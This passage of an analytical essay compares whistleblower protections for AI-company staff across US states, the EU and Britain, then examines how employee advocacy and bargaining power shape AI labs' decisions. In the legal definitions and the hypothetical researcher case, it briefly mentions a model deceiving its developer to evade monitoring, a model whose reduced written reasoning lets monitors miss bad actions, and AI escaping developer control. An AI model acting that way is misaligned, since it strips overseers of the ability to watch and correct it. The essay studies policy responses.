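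| US federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, failure to respond appropriately to a danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower terms, in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, allow some employees to report a danger even if their company has broken no law, but the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk".

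That term has a demanding definition, also available from FindLaw. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

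LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, argues that this threshold will discourage people from reporting because AI risks are new and hard to quantify. Under a literal reading, a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents or a huge cyberattack that a person directed. Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but they would still have to explain how a strange test result could lead to a disaster of that size.

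Only a "covered employee" can use this protection, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a court could read "covered employee" to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A product engineer who finds something alarming in the logs can't know which reading a court would choose. Contractors probably have no protection.

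SB 53 also helps other employees, because it makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework or to make materially misleading statements about following it. California's general law already protected any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency, so it now covers reports of these violations. This may be the most useful part of SB 53, because an employee can compare what the company did with what it promised, without estimating how many people could die, although a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

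Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. For the most serious concerns, this gives OpenAI's staff stronger rights than the company's own policy does.

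LawAI points out that SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who reports a hunch may therefore have no claim if the company identifies them and retaliates. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them.

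An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This matters because the company usually holds the records of its reasons. A judge can issue temporary orders while the case continues, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten colleagues. The state's own penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater risk for a large company.

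Protecting an employee who reports a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will address it. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. Ganz and Koch are more hopeful in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. They note that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert, and cite research showing that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously.

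### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But AI staff in the state can use section 740 of its Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). That section covers any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of victims. It protects individual contractors, and it protects employees who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. An engineer in New York who objects to releasing a model may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

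The main drawback is that employees usually have to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if they reasonably expect the company to hide evidence, or if the supervisor already knows and won't act.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's whistleblower terms almost word for word but leaves out the rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees. Both states require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's law. The Illinois act creates no new right to sue over violations, and retaliation is not among the violations that can lead to a fine of up to $3 million.

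Staff in Illinois will therefore depend mostly on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which already protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger". That Act may still protect an employee who can't show a risk to more than 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to the pattern of states protecting only reports of illegal acts, but Illinois is also an exception.

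### The European Union and Britain

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including volunteers, shareholders and the staff of contractors. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act.

A report under the directive must concern a breach of one of the EU laws it lists, so staff in Europe may also lack protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A company that ignores a serious danger may well have breached one of these duties. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically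 breaking it.

Employees can go to the authorities without telling their employer. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in any official EU language. Officials can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Employees can also go public if the authorities don't act in time, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report through the tool, but a California court would probably not apply European employment law if her company then dismissed her.

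Britain left the EU before it had to apply the directive. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added Britain's own rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker can report that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered, even if nobody has broken the law. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" to mean probable, or more probable than not. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster would struggle to meet that test unless she can also describe a smaller, more probable harm.

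British workers get protection most easily when they report concerns to their employer. They can also go to a regulator on an official list, but Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so a researcher at Google DeepMind would have to find an existing body responsible for the particular harm. Contract terms preventing a protected disclosure are void, so Google could not enforce DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clauses against such a report. Within seven days of dismissal, an employee can ask a tribunal to continue her pay until it hears the case.

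### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has six sponsors, three from each party. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging AI staff from talking to the federal government, including Congress.

The bill would protect reports of AI-related breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced system, and failures to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences against spies is a good example of the second kind of report. LawAI considers the third kind the most important part of the bill because an employee would not have to point to a broken law.

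The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the 1989 law for government employees, so courts have decades of experience with it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill also has no equivalent of California's "covered employee", so product engineers and recruiters could report a danger, not only safety researchers.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful employee would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Companies could not remove these rights by contract or force the employee into arbitration, which usually keeps a dispute out of public view.

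#### The "appropriately respond" condition

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They write that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition and that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. They fear that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could then point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection.

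The bill's wording makes this burden somewhat lighter than they suggest. It protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" meets the definition, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But she would have to defend two beliefs instead of one, and junior staff often don't know what executives have done about a problem. An employee who reports a danger to a regulator on the day she discovers it might also be too early, because the company has not had time to respond.

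#### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September its lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block.

In June Grassley and Coons had also introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass legislation. The bill was still unfinished on 1 December, when Lau and colleagues described a push to add stricter chip export controls to it. It is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment.

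The Great American AI Act, a 269-page House draft published in June, had its own whistleblower terms. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later split it up. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that the House Science Committee had passed 11 bills containing most of the package, but none had reached the floor. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in another committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined bill in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place or which of these bills, if any, now contains the whistleblower terms.

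The draft would also block state laws on how developers build AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress replaced SB 53's safety duties without adding whistleblower protection, employees in California could lose the right to report breaches of them. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

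### Gaps in the bill

The bill would make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against someone who makes a protected report, but it does nothing about agreements that deter people from reporting in the first place. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede reports to the commission, including through agreements they ask staff to sign. The commission can act even if the agreement never silenced anyone. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already does part of this. It forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports and requires companies to tell those employees about their rights.

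A second gap affects outside testers. Under the bill, an employer is someone who pays the person for work, so a developer could cut off an unpaid academic who reported a danger in its model. The bill would protect staff at a nonprofit evaluator from retaliation by the nonprofit, but not by the developer whose model they were testing. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The Supreme Court set some precedent for this in 2014, when it ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

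The bill also doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay would come to roughly $480,000–$620,000 for each year lost, which is about what the engineer would have earned anyway, so the doubling would add almost nothing. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows employees to recover vested equity, but courts have disagreed about unvested shares. Sayidali and colleagues say that one sentence listing equity clawbacks as retaliation would settle the matter for employees like Daniel Kokotajlo.

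Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees whose visas depend on their employer, and people who go public after official channels have failed. They propose presuming that any penalty within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the company can show otherwise, as California already does.

### Objections that employers can raise

An employee who reports a dangerous design may have to reveal trade secrets, and the bill has no rules on how regulators or congressional offices must store what they receive. Federal trade secret law already lets people give secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could argue that an employee who handed over a secret design to warn of a danger that breaks no law had no protection. Congress could help both employees and companies by creating a secure channel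 for such reports and stating that using it is lawful.

An employer could also argue that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a field in which respected researchers think AI may kill everyone. Almost any objection to a launch might then count as a protected report, and a manager who later dismissed the employee for poor work could expect a lawsuit. The word "specific" limits this risk, because a general fear of superintelligence would probably not qualify. A company that keeps good records can also defend a dismissal it would have made even without the report.

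The proposed 90-day rule is easier to abuse. An employee who expects to lose her job could file a report first and force the company to explain itself. The company could still win with evidence that the problems began earlier, but it would have to spend time and money on the case.

Smaller businesses object instead to the federal bill's breadth. It could cover almost any employer that uses AI, including a bank that uses it to assess loans, while SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest models. Broad coverage makes sense if the aim is to protect everyone who sees a dangerous use of AI, but it is harder to justify with examples that come almost entirely from a few frontier developers.

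### A researcher who tells a nonprofit evaluator

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company finds that its new model writes down much less of its reasoning than the previous one. The company's monitors now miss many of the bad actions that testers plant. She tells an engineer at a nonprofit evaluator that has a contract with the company, and the company dismisses her for it. Everyone agrees on what she said, unlike in the October dismissals at OpenAI.

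If the company had authorised the conversation, she would have a good defence against a charge of breaching confidentiality. But to challenge the dismissal, she would still need a law that protects what she did.

In California she is probably a covered employee, since her job is to assess this kind of risk. She might persuade a court that a model nobody can monitor could evade control and cause a catastrophe, but she would still lose under SB 53 because it doesn't list nonprofit evaluators among the people she can report to. If the company had promised in its safety framework to keep its models monitorable, she could argue that the change broke the law, but California's general whistleblower law doesn't list evaluators either. She could avoid this problem by reporting to the attorney general instead. Reporting to a member of Congress might not solve it, since LawAI doubts that "federal authority"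 in SB 53 covers members of Congress.

In New York she would have less trouble showing a danger, but her claim would fail for the same reason, since the evaluator she told is neither her supervisor nor a public body. The law would have protected her if she had told her supervisor. It would normally not have protected her if she had gone to the attorney general before telling the company.

Illinois comes closest to protecting the conversation itself. Its general law covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of them. The engineer she spoke to is not a supervisor, but the engineer's manager might be. If she had told the manager, and the manager had told her employer, she would have a reasonable claim. But the law's wording is unclear, and legislators probably didn't have AI evaluators in mind when they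 wrote it.

In the EU she would need to link the problem to the AI Act, perhaps by arguing that the company had not properly assessed the risk of losing control. A private conversation with an evaluator is not a report to an authority or a public disclosure, and it counts as an internal report only if the company has hired the evaluator to run its reporting channel. Sending the same information to the AI Office would protect her.

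British law can protect a worker who takes her concerns to a nonprofit. A tribunal would ask whether she reasonably believed the information was substantially true, whether she acted for personal gain and whether it was reasonable to tell that organisation. She would usually also need to have told her employer already, or to have had good reason to fear retaliation if she did. A DeepMind researcher who had raised the problem with her manager without result might win, if the tribunal accepted that the danger was likely enough.

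The federal bill would protect her report to a regulator or any member of Congress if she reasonably believed the company had not responded appropriately, but it would not protect her conversation with the evaluator. If the company had already set up a team to study monitorability, she and the company would argue about whether that was an appropriate response.

Each of these laws protects reports to her own employer if what she reports is serious enough. Telling her manager would therefore be the safest choice legally, but it would leave the information with the company whose decision worries her. Telling her manager also wouldn't protect her if she later talked to the evaluator, except perhaps in Britain. US legislators could protect that conversation by adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients.

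## When internal advocates change leaders' positions

An employee who tells her manager about a danger has taken the legally safest route, but someone more senior still has to act. Management researchers were studying how people get their leaders' attention long before frontier AI existed, and later studies looked at technology workers. Together, these studies suggest that a well-presented argument can win a small concession, while a large one usually requires leverage too.

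### Getting attention from the top

In 1993 the management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford used the term "issue selling" for attempts to make senior managers notice and understand a problem. Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management* describes their paper as a set of propositions for others to test, with no findings. Dutton and Ashford focused on middle managers, who work two or three levels below the chief executive and control fewer resources than the people above them. They studied the stage when leaders decide whether a problem exists, before anyone argues about the solution.

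In 1997 Dutton, Ashford and colleagues published two studies of how middle managers decide whether to raise an issue. The favourable conditions the managers mentioned most often were a supportive culture and top managers willing to listen.

*Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) analysed 82 accounts of issue selling and highlighted how managers presented an issue, whom they involved and when they raised it. The accounts came from 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. A safety researcher with an odd test result could apply all three findings by explaining how the behaviour might lead to another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, bringing along an engineer from the launch team, and speaking up before the company announces a launch date.

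This is evidence of what managers at one hospital believed worked for them. It also concerns getting attention, which is only part of what a safety researcher needs. Executives can understand her point and still decide that a delay would cost too much.

### What responsible-AI staff have experienced

Many technology companies employ "responsible AI" staff, who look for bias, privacy problems and other harms in products. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people doing such work at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Eleven did it voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most commonly said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from damaging press coverage. Some had learned to use the threat of such coverage in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative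 news outlet, found out.

In a few organisations, internal advocates persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, which sometimes made it easier to get money and staff. One person collected screenshots of bad algorithmic results and sent them to influential colleagues. But some interviewees had left their organisations within about a year of the interviews.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars, and on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. These staff generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but lacked support from leaders. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only when a launch was close. Academics had criticised one large company several times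 for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was "well-managed" and such problems rarely surfaced.

Successful advocates often avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Dutton and colleagues would call this packaging, and it works only when making a product safer also makes it better. Advocates also depended on personal relationships, which reorganisations kept breaking; one intern had three bosses in three months.

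The same intern worked at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that would convince managers they would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw any that did. The standard his managers had in effect set for changing their minds was very high, because it required him to predict the future.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers about ethical concerns of any kind, through a survey with 115 responses and 21 follow-up interviews. They found that the size of the request mattered a great deal. One engineer reported a possible bug in safety software for construction cranes, and his company quickly investigated and found a data entry error. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself. He thought that if he told the founders to shut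 down or lose him, they would reply, "Alright, leave, I guess." Engineers who worried about money or their immigration status had less power to get a concern resolved.

People with ethical concerns chose to answer this survey, so it can't show how common such concerns are. All three studies also deal mainly with ordinary software, or with harms such as bias and surveillance. A researcher who says a model may escape its developer's control might be taken more seriously, but she may also be asking for a much more expensive delay.

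IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, which researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo published in January 2026. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they have some authority to intervene, but how much varies. Regret is therefore a poor predictor of how many developers will object, let alone resign.

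### Where bargaining power comes from

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. He said researchers were in short supply, so each had a lot of power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens a review of campaigns between 2013 and 2019 with this remark. Borrowing from labour economics, Belfield defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or absorb one's own.

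Belfield considers five things that affect this power. Four of them favoured AI staff:

- Their employers sold online services that need constant maintenance, often to consumers who might react to bad publicity.
- The work needed rare skills, so a company could not carry on with a skeleton crew.
- Demand for such people exceeded supply.
- Staff seemed fairly willing to act together.

The fifth, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few staff belonged to unions and many had signed nondisclosure agreements. Belfield cites a small British survey as evidence that staff were willing to leave. In it, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

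Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) object in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* that Belfield discusses only a handful of well-known campaigns and doesn't convincingly explain why some succeed and others fail. They examined 150 actions from a public archive of technology workers' protests and described three successes in detail. One was the Project Maven campaign, and the other two involved several companies at once.

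After the 2016 US election, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build databases that target people by religion or national origin. They feared that Donald Trump would set up a register of Muslims. Twitter had been the only large technology company to oppose such a register publicly, but Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then made similar commitments. No contract for a register existed yet, so the companies did not have to give up any current business. The government did not pursue the idea, though nobody knows whether it would have done so without these commitments.

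In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. Amazon kept selling it for two years. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the face recognition business, and two days later Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. The staff letter probably made the suspension more likely, as did years of academic research and campaigning by civil rights groups. But Amazon acted only after a national crisis and a competitor's exit had made it much easier to stop.

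Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, used the same archive, which then held more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020. They found 25 that concerned AI, ten of which opposed a particular contract. In their account, workers turn to collective action when managers reject a warning or respond too weakly. They justify having a say in one of three ways: the system harms them, they helped build it, or they know better than others how it works. Frontier safety staff rely mainly on the third. Computer scientists made the same kind of claim in 1986, when 14 AT&T employees and 30 outside experts told President Reagan that the software for his planned missile defences would be too prone to error.

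### A simple bargaining model

Belfield's definition can be turned into a rough calculation. Leaders give in when refusing would cost them more than conceding:

(departures × cost of each) + (chance of delay × cost of delay) > cost of conceding

Suppose 400 engineers ask their company to drop a military contract that would earn it $150 million in profit. All numbers in this example are invented. Leaders expect 40 of the engineers to quit if they refuse. Replacing each one would cost $3 million, including the work lost in the meantime, or $120 million in total. There is also a 50% chance that the departures would delay a product, which would cost another $120 million, for an expected cost of $60 million. The leaders drop the contract because refusing would cost an expected $180 million, more than the profit they give up.

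**A rival wants the contract.** If the rival takes it and uses it to win other government business, the first company might lose another $80 million. That raises the cost of conceding to $230 million, so leaders refuse. Some engineers may also lose interest, since the military will get its software anyway.

If staff are easy to replace, so that each departure costs $1 million and the chance of delay falls to 25%, refusing their request costs only $70 million. Leaders therefore keep the contract and let people leave.

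If all companies commit together to refusing the original terms, the customer may come back with a contract that includes the limits staff wanted. Suppose the new contract still earns $100 million. Conceding to staff then costs the company only $50 million, so even staff who are easy to replace can win.

| Situation (invented figures, $ million) | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
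| Starting case | 180 | 150 | Concede |
| Rival takes the contract | 180 | 230 | Refuse |
| Staff easy to replace | 70 | 150 | Refuse |
| All companies commit | 180 | 50 | Concede |
| All commit, staff easy to replace | 70 | 50 | Concede |

A joint commitment depends on each company trusting the others to keep it. If a competitor breaks it, the companies that kept their word again lose $230 million. In this example, leaders whose staff are hard to replace would still concede unless they put the chance of a breach above 72%, while leaders whose staff are easy to replace would refuse once it passed 11%. Staff with little leverage therefore need a commitment that others can verify or enforce.

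Axios called the race between AI companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Far more money is also at stake than in a dispute over one contract. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a chief executive who slows down alone could lose far more than it would cost to replace a few hundred engineers.

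A competitor that wants the contract weakens the staff's position, but competitors can also strengthen it by trying to hire the staff, as Microsoft did when it offered jobs to OpenAI's employees in 2023.

The model leaves out several things. Leaders may worry that one concession will invite more demands, which makes them more reluctant to give in. A chief executive who already dislikes a contract will find it easier to drop. Leaders also have to guess how many people would really quit, and a signature is weak evidence because signing is so easy. They can often offer less than staff asked for, which may be why partial concessions are so common.

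### Thirteen cases compared

Six conditions might make leaders more likely to give way: staff are hard to replace, many sign, senior people join, the request is easy to meet or binds rivals too, an outside event has just made the issue urgent, and leaders are already inclined to agree. In the table, "many" means roughly 3% or more of the staff at one company or laboratory. An outside event can be an attack, a press investigation or a move by a government or another company. The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable.

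| Case | Hard to replace | Many sign | Senior people join | Cheap or binds rivals | Outside event | Leaders lean that way | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Cheap | Yes | No | Temporary |
| OpenAI, Altman's return, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | One director of four | Full |
| OpenAI, exit agreements, 2024 | No, had left | No | No | Cheap | Yes | Unclear | Full, except mutual terms |
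| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Mostly had left | No | No | Partly cheap | Yes | Unclear | Partial |
| Letter for SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Binds rivals | No | Some companies | None |
| OpenAI, former staff on restructuring, 2025 | No, had left | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partial |
| OpenAI, limits on military use, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Binds some rivals | Yes | Partly | Partial |
| Google, classified military work, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
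| OpenAI, super PAC, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Cheap | No | No | Partial |
| Google DeepMind, union campaign, 2024–26 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No | None so far |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binds rivals | Yes | At OpenAI and Anthropic | Partial |
| Calls for a pause, September 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partial |
| OpenAI, keeping reasoning readable, 2026 | Unclear | No | No | Binds rivals | Yes | Partly | None so far |

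The requests that succeeded differ most clearly from those that failed in how much the company had to give up. All three requests that asked for little won something, even though the leaders had not clearly been in favour. The Maven contract was worth $9 million, and OpenAI said it had never used its power to take back equity. By contrast, in a 2019 letter listed by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 290 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract with the US Army, and Microsoft went ahead with it.

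Requests for rules that would also bind rivals have been less successful than the model implies, partly because a company can't grant them alone. Newsom could veto SB 1047 regardless of what the signatories' employers thought, and only governments can build the international system that *Pacing the Frontier* called for. Company leaders could support that petition without immediately giving anything up, so their support is weaker evidence that they changed their position than cancelling a contract would be.

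Google's military disputes in 2018 and 2026 make the most useful comparison. Both times, its AI engineers were hard to replace and other suppliers were willing to do the work. The 2026 campaign drew a far smaller share of the staff, about 0.3% compared with just under 5% in 2018, and by then Google's leaders had changed their minds about military work and dropped the weapons pledge. More senior people supported the second campaign, but their signatures didn't make up for either change.

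The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements shows that a few people can change a company's policy without threatening to quit. Kokotajlo had already left, and most of the pressure came from published documents that contradicted the company's statements. This fits what Rakova and colleagues heard about the power of bad press. *A Right to Warn* followed within weeks but achieved less, probably because it asked several companies to make broad changes instead of asking one to remove a clause that anyone could read.

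An outside event preceded 11 of the 13 campaigns, including three of the four that have won nothing. Such events seem to explain the timing of campaigns better than their outcomes. A crisis makes the dangers of doing nothing easier to see, but it can also make conceding riskier for leaders. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic alarmed staff at Google and OpenAI, but also showed their executives what might happen if they refused the Pentagon.

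### Quiet successes and leaders who already agreed

The most effective advocacy may leave no public record. A researcher might, for example, privately persuade her manager that the company should change a test. Leaders may also avoid a decision because they expect staff to fight it. Belfield describes employees as possible "veto players", whose agreement a change requires, and suggests that managers and the US government had not expected them to play that role over military AI. After Maven, executives could consider likely protests before signing contracts, and outsiders would never hear about the ones they turned down.

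Some failures also go unrecorded. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's archive contains only actions that news outlets reported, mostly in English, and 58% of them took place at seven large American companies. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Figures are uncertain even for famous cases. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give 5,000 signatures for the Maven letter, Boag and colleagues give 4,000, and Belfield gives 3,000. The counts differ partly because the letter kept gaining support.

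Private organising is hard for outsiders to track, even in a well-reported year. The Irish Times reported that after the Hugging Face attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. After Coxon resigned, many staff talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners. If those conversations changed an executive's mind, the public would see only the executive's announcement.

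Thirteen cases are also far too few to separate six conditions, which can combine in 64 ways even if each is only yes or no. Several cases involve the same company, and some people took part in more than one. Staff may also put more effort into campaigns they expect to win. If so, signatures would correlate with success even if they didn't cause it.

Advocacy also looks effective when leaders already agree with it. Anthropic already favoured a coordinated way to pause, so *Pacing the Frontier* can't have created that position, though it may have made it harder to abandon. Maven is better evidence of staff influence, because Google's sales team had wanted more military work and the company reversed course after staff protested.

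### When AI does more of the research

Belfield thought staff might lose power as universities trained more AI specialists, or if companies moved from research to more routine work. He did not discuss whether AI might do much of the work itself. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Anthropic also warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

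In the bargaining model, automation can make each departure less disruptive. Suppose AI tools let the remaining engineers cover half of a departing colleague's work and halve the chance of a delay. Leaders would then hold out until they expected more than 80 people to leave, up from 30 in the starting case.

The engineers who refused to build Google's air gap in 2018 had power because the company needed them, or people like them, to do the work. With a good coding model, a manager might need only one willing engineer. The model could also help a company keep its services running longer during a strike, which would weaken the argument that AI companies can't withstand strikes because their systems need too much maintenance.

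But the 80% figure doesn't show that Anthropic could manage without four-fifths of its engineers. The company measured it itself, and a high figure makes the product it sells look capable. A share of code is also weak evidence of who chose the experiment, noticed a wrong result or decided the code was safe to use. A model can write a thousand lines of routine tests while a person spends the day on one design decision. To judge the effect on staff power, outsiders would need to know how much a project is delayed when its people leave.

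Automation could even make some employees more powerful for a while. An engineer who directs dozens of AI agents may do the work of a whole team, so losing her would hurt the company more. If each departure in the example cost $6 million instead of $3 million, 40 resignations would cost $240 million, not counting the cost of any delay. The damage would depend largely on whether a colleague could take over her agents within a day or would need months to understand what they were doing.

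Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares freely, more of them will be able to afford to quit or to risk a dispute with the company. This would happen just as the company was becoming more able to manage without their work.

The effect will probably differ by job. Engineers who mostly write code are likely to lose leverage first. People who must give approval under company rules, such as those who control access to model weights, could keep theirs longer, but executives can rewrite those rules. A law that required a named person to sign off on a dangerous model would be harder to remove. Staff who want such a law have a reason to campaign for it while their employers still depend on them.

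Employees can also influence a company by revealing what they know, as the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements showed. Even employees who are easy to replace can do this, but only if they have seen something to reveal. If AI agents run most experiments and other AI systems check the results, fewer people will be in a position to notice a problem, and a company looking for a leaker will have fewer people to question.
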